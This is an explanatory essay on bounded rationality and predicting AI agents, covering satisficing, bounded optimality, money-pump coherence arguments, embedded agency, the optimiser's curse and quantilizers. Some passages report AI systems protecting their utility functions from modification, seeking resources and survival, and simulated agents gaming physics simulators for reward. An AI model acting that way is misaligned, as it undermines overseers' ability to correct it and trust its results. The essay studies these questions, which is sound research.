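# AI agents as bounded optimisers: what changes when predicting their behaviour

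## Bounded rationality and the ideal it replaces

A boundedly rational agent chooses as well as it can with incomplete knowledge, limited time and finite computing power. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, developed the idea in the 1950s as an alternative to the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory, and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. Simon wrote mostly about people and firms, but computers influenced the idea from early on. Barros's *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality* traces much of it to his work from 1952 at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute. Programs for machines with very little memory could not maximise anything without drastic simplification, and this pushed Simon towards a theory of choice without maximising.

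AI agents are systems that choose actions to pursue a goal, such as a robot that plans its own routes or a language model that does office tasks with software tools. They too have limited computing power and incomplete information about the world. A *bounded optimiser* is an agent that searches imperfectly for good actions and judges them by a simplified model of the world. This *world model* is the agent's representation of how the world works and what its actions would cause. It may be an explicit map, or it may be evident only from the agent's behaviour. Simon held that a limited agent acts rationally only with respect to its own simplified model, and that predicting the agent therefore requires knowing that model. If this is true of AI systems, knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict what it will do.

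### The ideal utility maximiser

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it:

EU(a) = Σ p(s | a) × u(s), summed over the outcomes s.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach an upper floor by lift or by ramp. The lift takes 2 minutes when it works, but one time in ten it jams and the trip takes 30. The ramp always takes 6. If the utility of a trip is minus the number of minutes, then

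EU(lift) = 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−30) = −4.8
EU(ramp) = −6

and the lift is the better choice. With a jam one time in five, the lift's expected utility falls to −7.6 and the ramp wins. The choice flips when the chance of a jam passes one in seven. An *ideal utility maximiser* always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given correct probabilities and unlimited computation.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent with sufficiently orderly preferences behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the conditions for options that attach known probabilities to a fixed list of consequences. The agent can rank any two options, and its rankings never run in a circle. No option is infinitely better than another, so if an option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two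 is exactly as good as it. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. If these conditions hold, there is a utility function for which the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The theorem does not specify how the agent arrives at its preferences.

The definition above requires "correct probabilities", which makes its ideal stronger than the classical one. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) points out that classical decision theory takes the expectation over the agent's own beliefs and does not require omniscience. A robot that puts the chance of a jam at 5 per cent and takes the lift is perfectly rational in that sense, even if the true figure is 20 per cent. But an observer who wants to predict the robot without looking inside it needs the stronger version,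 because the observer can find out the true figure but not the robot's estimate.

Even the weaker version is very demanding. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so the theory requires them to compute it before betting, however much effort that takes. Savage suspected that accounting for the effort of thinking within the theory would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

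### Simon's argument and satisficing

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) begins with what economists assumed about "economic man": ample knowledge of the relevant surroundings, stable preferences, and enough computational skill to find the best action available. To maximise expected utility, an agent must value every possible outcome, so it has to describe them all in advance and cannot allow for consequences it did not foresee. It must also rank the outcomes consistently and know how probable each one is under each action. Simon found no evidence that people do, or could, perform these computations when choices are at all complex. The evidence for his alternative was also thin. By his own account, it rested on common experience and casual observation.

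The alternative is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. In Simon's example, someone selling a house fixes an acceptable price, called the aspiration level, and sells to the first buyer who meets it. Simon works out the best acceptance price in an appendix. A small case with invented numbers shows how the two procedures differ. A seller has three days, receives one offer a day of $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, each equally likely, and must take whatever comes on the last day. By Simon's rule, the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. The last day brings $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything less. Before the second offer arrives, the seller can therefore expect (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) / 3 = $16,000, so on the first day the seller should hold out for $18,000.

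A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level of $15,000 gets $16,333 on average, 2 per cent less than the optimal seller's $16,667. The satisficer does not need to know how likely the offers are, whereas the optimal seller needs nearly complete knowledge of the offers on all later days. The difference between them matters for predicting the sale, however, because the optimal seller refuses a first offer of $15,000 and the satisficer accepts it.

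Real aspiration levels change, and Simon supposed that they rise when good options are easy to find and fall when good options are hard to find. The fall also keeps the agent from searching forever. Satisficing can greatly reduce the work of choosing. Simon tried it on two chess positions in which sixteen further moves, eight a side, allowed about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 of them, because he looked only for a clearly winning line and gave up on a move once he found a good reply to it.

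An agent that accepts the first adequate option can be hard to predict. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. When several moves would do, Simon thought it very hard to predict which one the player would choose, because no theory gave the order in which players examine their moves. The house sale is easier to predict, because anyone can observe the order in which the buyers arrive.

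The term "bounded rationality" first appeared in print in Simon's *Models of Man* (1957). It named the principle that the mind's capacity to solve complex problems is very small compared with the problems it would have to solve to behave in an objectively rational way. Barros argues that this principle is essentially negative, because it denies that agents achieve the ideal but leaves open what they do instead. Satisficing and search supply the positive account, which Simon later called procedural rationality. If we know only that an agent is bounded, we can rule out the forecast that it will behave ideally, but we can't yet predict what it will do.

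### Three ways to fall short

Economic man has knowledge, computing skill and stable preferences, and an agent can lack any of them.

The robot's world model may be wrong. For example, it may have recorded the chance of a jam as 5 per cent when it is 20 per cent. An *off-model situation* is one in which the model is wrong about something that matters to the choice. The robot's search may be imperfect even when its figures are right, because it never considers the ramp or stops at the first way up that looks tolerable. Finally, its aims may be unstable, so that it ranks speed above battery life in one trial and below it in the next, though nothing in the situation explains the change.

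An agent's preferences can change over time without being inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the conditions on preference apply at a single moment, so someone who prefers tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday has broken none of them. Simon also allowed for genuine change, since an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. A person who compares two jobs on salary, climate and pleasantness of work may also have no common scale for them. But a forecaster who learned yesterday's ranking will predict today's choice wrongly whether the agent was inconsistent or changed its mind.

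Limits on knowledge and limits on computation are also hard to separate. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon's list of limits (uncertainty about consequences, ignorance of some of the alternatives, and computations too complex to carry out) and the warning that these "tend to merge". In chess, the rules leave nothing uncertain, yet a player is unsure who stands better, only because the player cannot calculate far enough. A workable test is to ask what would correct the mistake. If more computation on the same model would correct it, as it would for the chess player, the search was at fault. The model was at fault if the agent would make the same choice after unlimited computation and only a correct picture of the world would change it.

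### The best program for a given machine

Simon described how limited agents choose, but did not give a general standard for how well they could do so. Russell and Subramanian offer one for machines, after rejecting three others. A *perfectly rational* agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given the information it has. Since computation takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually returns the action that was right when it started to deliberate; such a chess program finds the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A *metalevel rational* agent chooses the best combination of computations and final action. But choosing which computations to run itself takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem.

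*From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* links a suspected infinite regress in theories of bounded rationality to one reading of them, on which the agent itself performs the optimisation. The agent would then have to think about how much to think, and so on. An observer can still describe an agent as trading off utility against effort when the agent only tries random samples until one meets its aspiration level.

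*Bounded optimality*, the standard that Russell and Subramanian prefer, leaves the optimising to whoever designs the agent. Let M be a machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. Write V(l, M, **E**) for the average utility of the histories that result when program l runs on M in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is then

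l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L(M),

that is, the program with the highest average. Perfect rationality is the same maximisation carried out over every possible rule from observations to actions, including rules that no program on M can follow in time. A chess program that searches to the end of the game would choose ideal moves and lose on the clock. The bounded-optimal program takes the clock into account, because the definition scores what happens when the program actually runs.

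In one example, three decision procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a fixed deadline of six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second procedure, and with a deadline of eight seconds, it runs the seven-second one. The goal and the information are the same in both cases, but the action may differ.

Bounded optimality has two drawbacks as a forecasting tool. First, the best program is usually unknown. Russell and Subramanian say they are not ready to name it for chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Second, "best" means best on average over **E**, so a bounded-optimal program can still do badly, predictably and repeatedly, in an environment that is rare in **E** or absent from it.

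### A robot with a wrong map

A delivery robot drives between the same two buildings every morning, and its goal is to arrive as soon as possible. Its map stores only street lengths, which the robot divides by speed to estimate that route A takes 10 minutes and route B takes 20. Route B does take 20 minutes, but a closure on route A forces a detour, so that trip takes 40. The map has no entry for the closure, and the robot cannot revise a travel time after a slow trip.

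An observer who knows the goal and the streets and assumes ideal choice predicts that the robot will take B, while one who has seen its map predicts A. The robot takes A and loses 20 minutes. It does the same every day after that, because nothing that happens on the road can change the numbers it compares. Its map is a *misspecified model*, a world model that cannot fit the truth whatever values its parameters take. If the map had only contained an outdated travel time that the robot could correct, one or two bad mornings might have been enough to make it switch to B.

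Whether the robot is irrational depends on the sense of "rational". Simon, quoted in Heukelom's *What Simon Says* (2007), calls a decision "objectively" rational if it is in fact the right one for the given values, and "subjectively" rational if it does as well as possible relative to what the agent actually knows. Taking A is subjectively rational but objectively a mistake. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* (2024) uses the same structure to model compulsions such as repeated handwashing. Its simulated agents work out the best policy for the world as they assume it to be, then act in a real world where the assumption is false. Their behaviour looks irrational to an observer with other beliefs.

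The robot might even be bounded-optimal. If closures are rare across the cities where it could work, and storing them would take memory it needs for something else, the best program for its machine may well leave them out.

However, knowing a robot's map is not always enough to predict its route. If there is also a route C that takes 8 minutes both on the map and in reality, a robot that compares every route on its map takes C. A satisficing robot, which accepts the first route it finds that takes under 15 minutes, still takes A if it examines A first. To predict that choice, an observer needs to know the robot's search order and stopping rule as well as its map.

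### Two recipes for prediction

There are accordingly two ways to predict what an agent will do, which Simon (1985), in *Human Nature in Politics*, sets out almost as recipes:

1. Goal plus real world. Find the action that best serves the agent's goal in the situation as it actually is. No other fact about the agent is needed, or would be of any use.
2. Goal plus the agent's model plus its search procedure. Find the action that this procedure would select in the situation as the agent represents it. The real situation matters only so far as it affects that representation.

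The first recipe takes much less work because, as Simon put it in 1976, it makes the rationality of behaviour depend on the actor in only one respect, the actor's goals. In the best-known defence of this simplification, the economist Milton Friedman argued that no theory is fully realistic, and that a theory is realistic enough if its predictions are good enough for the purpose. That is a fair reply as long as the two recipes give the same prediction, which they do whenever the agent's model is right about what matters to the choice and its search finds the best option. This may be so for much everyday behaviour. If A were open, for example, both observers of the two-route robot would predict A, and studying the map would not improve the prediction.

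Simon replied that economists use the second recipe too when they have something surprising to explain. John Maynard Keynes's theory of the business cycle relies on workers mistaking a rise in money wages for a rise in what their wages will buy. In the theory of Robert Lucas, a far more orthodox economist, businessmen mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in their own industry's prices. In both theories everyone otherwise behaves rationally, and the cycle comes from one specific error in how workers or businessmen understand prices. The assumption of rationality alone would not have predicted that error.

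But the second recipe requires facts that may be hard to get: what the agent represents, what it leaves out, the order in which it considers its options and when it stops. An observer can read a robot's map from its memory, but can't yet do the same fully, if at all, for a language model. Some AI theorists argue that sufficiently capable agents will come to resemble the ideal. If so, the first recipe would be enough for them. Even with these facts, the second recipe predicts only the agent's choice. To predict when the robot will arrive, an observer has to look at the real street, because the 40 minutes are not on the robot's map.

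## Arguments over whether capable agents must become utility maximisers

The best-known argument that capable agents come to resemble ideal utility maximisers starts from the idea that inconsistent agents cause themselves losses. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, applied it to AI systems that can improve themselves. According to an abstract on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), such systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour, and almost all of them will therefore protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess program that also has to play checkers. The program must weigh the two games against each other before it can choose between them, and a utility function can record those weights.

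### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with an apple and 100 pence, and meets a trader who has all three.

| Swap | Agent now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | apple | 100p |
| apple for banana | banana | 99p |
| banana for carrot | carrot | 98p |
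| carrot for apple | apple | 97p |

The agent has its apple back and is three pence poorer. Since the agent's preferences have not changed, the trader can repeat the same trades, and after 33 rounds the agent has an apple and one penny. No utility function over the three foods fits these preferences, because the apple would need a utility higher than its own.

Philosophers call this a money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, tells a similar story about pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He points out that the loss does not show which topping the agent ought to prefer. Three toppings have six possible strict rankings, and any of them would stop the agent from trading in a circle.

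An agent can also lose by trading at inconsistent exchange rates. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. She gave four apples for each orange she acquired, but got only two and three apples for the oranges she traded away. If she had made every trade at the same exchange rate, she could not have lost one kind of fruit without gaining some of the other.

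The philosopher Adam Bales turns these examples into an explicit argument about AI systems that are roughly as capable as people or more so. Slightly reworded, the premises in Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, are:

1. If an agent violates any of the conditions of the expected utility theorem, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a certain loss.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not be open to exploitation of this kind.
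3. Knowing that a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

The first two premises imply that capable systems meet all the conditions and so behave as if they maximised expected utility. The third premise would make this conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three as stated, but thinks weaker versions may hold.

### Does every violation lead to a loss?

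Circular preferences violate only one of the theorem's four conditions. Another, continuity, rules out options that are infinitely better or worse than others. Consider an agent that will not accept any risk of some disaster in exchange for a modest improvement. Bales shows that it would pay a penny to avoid a risk of the disaster, whether that risk was 10 per cent, 0.01 per cent or smaller still. These choices seem strange but do not guarantee a loss, because each penny reduces the risk of an outcome that the agent ranks as intolerable. A system built to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people.

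Such a system would not be easy to cheat either. A swindler could promise it infinite value for £100, but it would still have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more elsewhere. Bales concludes that nobody has a real argument that agents must satisfy continuity to avoid exploitation. Theorists can drop the condition and still build formal models of the agent, but those models rule out less behaviour.

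Completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options, is more disputed. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If this person were indifferent, as they would be between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they may still have no preference after we add the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one cannot be an expected utility maximiser.

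A trader can try to money-pump such an agent. Suppose it holds the egg and the dollar. Its preferences allow it to swap them for the album and then swap the album for the egg alone, which would leave it a dollar poorer. However, its preferences don't require it to make either swap. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once it has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses to swap the album for the egg alone.

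Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and contain no cycles, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. The last two conditions are demanding for a bounded agent. Thornley argues that when they fail, the fault lies in the agent's knowledge or reasoning, not in its preferences. This answers the claim that incomplete preferences are themselves defective, but a bounded agent that has them might still lose money.

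The policy also makes the agent harder to predict, because an observer has to know what the agent has already refused as well as what is now on offer. When choosing between the album and the plain egg, the agent may take either if it was never offered the egg with the dollar, but must take the album if it has turned that offer down.

If completeness fails, so do some of the arguments for the theorem's other conditions. Thornley notes that Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for the theorem's conditions, assumes complete preferences when arguing for the other three. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves, but does not develop this idea.

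### The gain from completing one's preferences

Defenders of the argument have a different reply, which is that an agent with gaps would do better to fill them. John Wentworth and David Lorell make this case in *Why Not Subagents?*, although Wentworth had earlier argued that incomplete preferences were harmless. Their example is a pair of people who share a pizza and can each veto any change of topping. Their utilities for three toppings are:

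| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, yet the vetoes sometimes leave them stuck with mushroom.

Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. John loses 1 whenever mushroom becomes anchovy and gains 2 whenever anchovy becomes pepperoni. David gains 2 on the first change and loses 1 on the second. If the two changes happen equally often, each man gains 1 overall for every pair of changes. If one kind of offer is more common, they can randomise whether each concession takes effect, with probabilities that make the changes balance. Once both concessions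 are in force, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, and has become a utility maximiser.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch that still needs rigorous treatment. It assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. It is also less clear that a single agent would prefer the commitment to its existing policy. John and David each have complete preferences and can each count a gain, but a single agent that cannot compare the egg with the album has no such gains to add up. A designer or a training process could still complete the agent's preferences from outside, even if the agent had no reason to do so. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can shut down.

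### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

The argument for the second premise is that people will work hard to make AI systems competent. Developers keep the systems that perform well and drop those that do not, and they increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this work should remove exploitability.

Bales responds that some institutions have survived fierce competition despite being exploitable. Suppose a company's board has three members who vote on options X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The board's preferences are circular even though each member's are consistent. Companies still decide by majority vote, so either circular preferences rarely harm them or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

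An agent with circular preferences loses money only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Most real exploitation works by other means. Fraudsters supply false information, and skilled investors profit from knowing more about the market. A perfectly consistent agent is as vulnerable to these as any other. The delivery robot with the wrong map also loses time every morning, even though it satisfies all the theorem's conditions.

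Consistency also takes effort that an agent could otherwise use to, for example, understand financial markets better. A coarser description of the world can make exact maximisation feasible, but the agent can then make mistakes wherever the description leaves out something important.

Self-improvement may not help either. Suppose an AI system with circular preferences among A, B and C trains a successor, and the successor gets a consistent ranking with A above C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so from its point of view the successor wastes resources on making things worse. The money pump gives an agent a reason to escape from its circle, but each way out means giving up one of its present preferences. (Proofs about self-modification by limited agents come in the next section.)

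In Bales's account, pressure for competence still pushes AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, most of all in situations that they meet often or where exploitation is a serious danger. This forecast is plausible, but it offers the least support for the first recipe in the unusual situations where a forecaster most needs help.

### Does the conclusion predict anything?

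Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that even if every capable agent maximised expected utility, knowing this would not let us predict what any of them will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns a positive utility to each action the agent takes and zero to every alternative.

Bales gives even the agent in the fruit trades a utility function, one that depends on the time: a banana is worth more than an apple at the first trade, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third. On this description, the agent paid a penny each time to get what it wanted. People who pay to fly abroad and then pay to fly home also end up where they began with less money, and nobody thinks the airline has tricked them. Katja Grace uses this case in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply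 a force for goal-directed behavior*, which sets out the objection before arguing against it.

Whether behaviour counts as inconsistent depends on what the utilities attach to. If they attach only to the state of the world at a moment, the traveller's behaviour is inconsistent, which seems too harsh, but if they attach to whole histories, no sequence of actions can be inconsistent. A forecaster has to choose something in between, and the theorem doesn't specify what.

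Defenders reply that if developers reward a system for results, training will remove any tendency to go in circles, because circles waste time and resources and so earn lower scores. An agent that likes going in circles is conceivable, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. This is a good reply, and it restores some content to the claim that capable agents must become utility maximisers. We could also give the claim content by fixing in advance what counts as the same outcome and then asking a system to make many choices, as researchers do when they measure language models' preferences.

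But in both cases the prediction comes from the added information. If we know that training rewarded a system for winning chess games, we can predict that it will try to win them, whether or not it meets all four conditions. Bales notes that if its utility function gives one point for every game won, with no limit of time or place, one can also argue that it will seek resources and try to survive. That argument depends on the goal being open-ended. The next section covers the formal proofs about power-seeking.

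Bales observes that even if we know an agent's utility function, the claim that it maximises expected utility is empty unless its probabilities are also constrained. Money pump arguments concern whether an agent's preferences are consistent, and related betting arguments concern whether its probabilities are consistent, but neither kind addresses whether those probabilities are accurate. At best, then, these arguments show that capable agents are classical maximisers. Showing that they are *ideal utility maximisers* also requires showing that they have accurate world models.

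### An agent smaller than its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a general reason to think that no agent's world model can be complete. It contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. She is also part of it, so a complete model would have to include a fully detailed model of herself, which would be as big as she is.

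AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, gives Alexei's situation a mathematical form. At each step the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r. At step k, AIXI chooses

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where m is the last step. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that represents a possible world. The final sum includes every program that would have produced exactly this sequence of observations and rewards in response to these actions. Each program gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program of 10 bits counts for 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits for about a millionth. Short programs, which stand for simple worlds, therefore count for most. AIXI multiplies this weight by the total reward that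 the sequence would bring. It then works back from the last step to the present one, summing over what the environment might do and choosing the best action at each point.

No computer can run AIXI. Computing the final sum exactly would require the eventual output of every possible program, and no general procedure can determine even whether an arbitrary program ever stops. AIXI can therefore learn about computable worlds only because it is not computable. It is also outside the set of worlds it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains it.

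Even AIXI has stronger guarantees for its predictions than for its actions. Its predictions are nearly as good as those of any computable predictor. If it gives a hypothesis an initial weight of 1/1,024, its total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, however long it runs. But the existing proofs that its actions are good assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. A smaller agent may have no correct hypothesis, which makes its world model a *misspecified model*. A later section covers how such agents learn.

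The argument from size is stronger than the money pump in one respect, because it applies to every physical agent, however capable. But it shows only that an agent's model must leave things out, not that the omissions matter to any particular choice. A delivery robot, for example, loses nothing by having no model of the atoms in the road. Demski and Garrabrant also allow that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe. It would then have the right model but lack the computing power to work out most of what follows from it.

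An agent that does not know all the consequences of its beliefs will accept some bets that are certain to lose, and anyone who has worked out the relevant consequence can offer them. Savage's person betting on a remote digit of π, for example, can lose this way to someone who has computed the digit. So the second premise fails for every computable agent if we take it literally. Researchers can weaken the premise to cover only bets that rest on quickly computable facts, but an agent that satisfies the weaker version could still lose to an opponent with more computing power.

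### Small worlds and harder problems

Savage himself thought that expected utility theory suits small worlds and is less useful in large ones. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, reports that Savage used two proverbs to distinguish the two. In a small world it is always feasible to "look before you leap", meaning that the agent can consider every relevant possibility before acting. In a large world it can cross some bridges only when it comes to them, because it cannot foresee what it will find there.

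Because the AI systems of the time were narrow, Naudé inferred that they were confined to small worlds and that worries about their goals might therefore be less urgent. General-purpose agents have since made that inference outdated. The distinction is still useful because the same agent may face a small world in one task and a large one in the next. The house sale with three possible offers is a small world, and any computer can solve it exactly. Negotiating the sale of a company is a large world, because the other side may propose something nobody has thought of.

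On a fixed problem, growing capability closes the gap between a bounded optimiser and an ideal one. Naudé goes further and expects error correction to drive AI systems inevitably towards the economist's perfectly rational agent, since they can unlearn biases that people cannot. But people give more capable agents longer and more open-ended tasks, and the agents' surroundings come to include other capable agents. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. A better mapmaker does not help if the builders improve as well. If two agents each try to predict the other by simulating it in full, neither simulation ever finishes.

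Yudkowsky concedes that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute, but argues that a powerful AI system may still look consistent to us. If it goes in circles because a problem is too hard for it, the problem is also too hard for us, so we will not notice the circle. He may well be right about how such a system would look, but the first recipe still fails because it requires the observer to find the best action. An agent's capability makes some outcomes easier to predict, but leaves the observer unable to predict the actions that lead to them. For example, a weak chess player watching a strong program can predict that it will win, but not what its next move will be.

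### From limited agents to limited alignment

Two recent position papers draw conclusions for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. It concludes that developers should stop treating human preferences as the target. AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and the people they affect should negotiate those standards. The claim about rational agents fits the objections from Thornley and Bales, but the failure of the exploitability argument does not establish the proposal about what to build.

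*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) adapts Simon's idea of bounded rationality, defining bounded alignment as behaviour that is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone it affects. Minai argues that nothing better is possible, even in principle. A useful general agent, such as a robot that looks after patients in a nursing home, needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning. These attributes also enable it to deceive, disobey and do harm, and nobody can anticipate every situation it will meet. Minai therefore recommends building agents that are more like animals and teaching them values in stages, as people teach children.

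The analogy is loose, despite the shared term, because Simon's satisficer applies a threshold to its own options, whereas Minai's threshold applies to other people's reactions. An agent could satisfice and still be dangerous if the first plan that met its aspiration level was harmful. Minai's argument also concerns what such agents could do. It gives good reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee their behaviour in every situation, but it does not establish how often, or in which situations, they would behave badly.

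## Proofs about agents that search imperfectly

Every physical agent has an incomplete world model, so its estimates of what its actions will achieve contain errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even if an agent overestimates as often as it underestimates, the option with the highest estimate tends to be one it has overestimated. An agent that chooses that option therefore gets, on average, a worse result than it expected.

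### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an agent compares n options that are all really worth 0. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent error, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate falls below some level x only if all n estimates do. This has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single estimate falls below x. As the number of options grows, this probability shrinks and the highest estimate rises:

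| Options compared | Average estimate of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

With 100 options, the agent expects to gain 2.5 but gains nothing, even though each estimate was unbiased before the agent chose among them. An error common to all the estimates would not grow this way, because it does not affect which option the agent chooses.

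The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original figures, consider a choice among three options. If the true values are equal, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If they are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07, and the agent picks the best option 98 per cent of the time.

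In the table above, the agent is disappointed but loses nothing, since no other option was better. It can lose a great deal when its model is less reliable for some options than for others. Suppose it has one familiar plan, which it correctly values at 2, and some unfamiliar plans, each worth 0, whose values it estimates with the same errors as before. With 10 unfamiliar plans, all their estimates fall below 2 in 79 per cent of cases, so the agent usually takes the familiar plan and gains 1.6 on average. With 100, it takes the familiar plan only 10 per cent of the time and gains 0.2 on average. With 1,000, it almost never takes the familiar plan, and its average gain is close to 0.

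The agent searches further in the last case than in the first, but its model is no worse. The extra search leads it to the plans about which the model is most wrong, because a high estimate is partly a sign of a large error. Harder search over a flawed model therefore leads to *off-model situations*.

An observer who knows the true values and assumes ideal choice will predict the familiar plan every time. An observer can predict that the agent will abandon the familiar plan and be disappointed if they know how many unfamiliar plans there are and how large the agent's estimation errors tend to be. Predicting which unfamiliar plan the agent will take also requires seeing the individual estimates.

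Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: the agent should move each estimate towards a typical value, and move the less reliable estimates further. Suppose true values are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1. Plan A has an estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, and plan B has an estimate of 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The adjusted estimates are

A: 3 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.6
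B: 2 × 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 1.6

so the agent should prefer B. The adjustment removes the disappointment if the agent knows how true values vary and how large its errors are. An agent with a *misspecified model* may know neither, and it is likely to be most overconfident about the options where it most needs the adjustment.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. The optimiser's curse is a mild case, because if the errors are normally distributed, going from 10 options to 1,000 only doubles the winner's average error.

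Other errors grow much faster. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes "extremal Goodhart", in which aggressive optimisation of a proxy is likely to lead outside the range where the proxy is useful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of systems that learned to swim or walk in simulated physics. Some moved by exploiting errors in how the simulator handled collisions, which gave them free energy. A randomly chosen way of moving would hardly ever exploit such an error, but a strong search for speed can find one. Demski and Garrabrant add that a large and varied enough space of options is bound to include some that amount to adversarial strategies.

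### Quantilizers

If strong search causes the trouble, an agent could search less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed a precise way to do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal and illustrates its motivation with an agent that might cause a stock market crash while maximising its winnings, because nobody included crashes in its utility function.

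A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a human trader would take each one. It ranks the actions by their estimated utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what remains, in proportion to D. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10 per cent. With q = 1 the agent imitates the trader, and as q approaches 0 it becomes more like a maximiser restricted to actions the trader might conceivably take.

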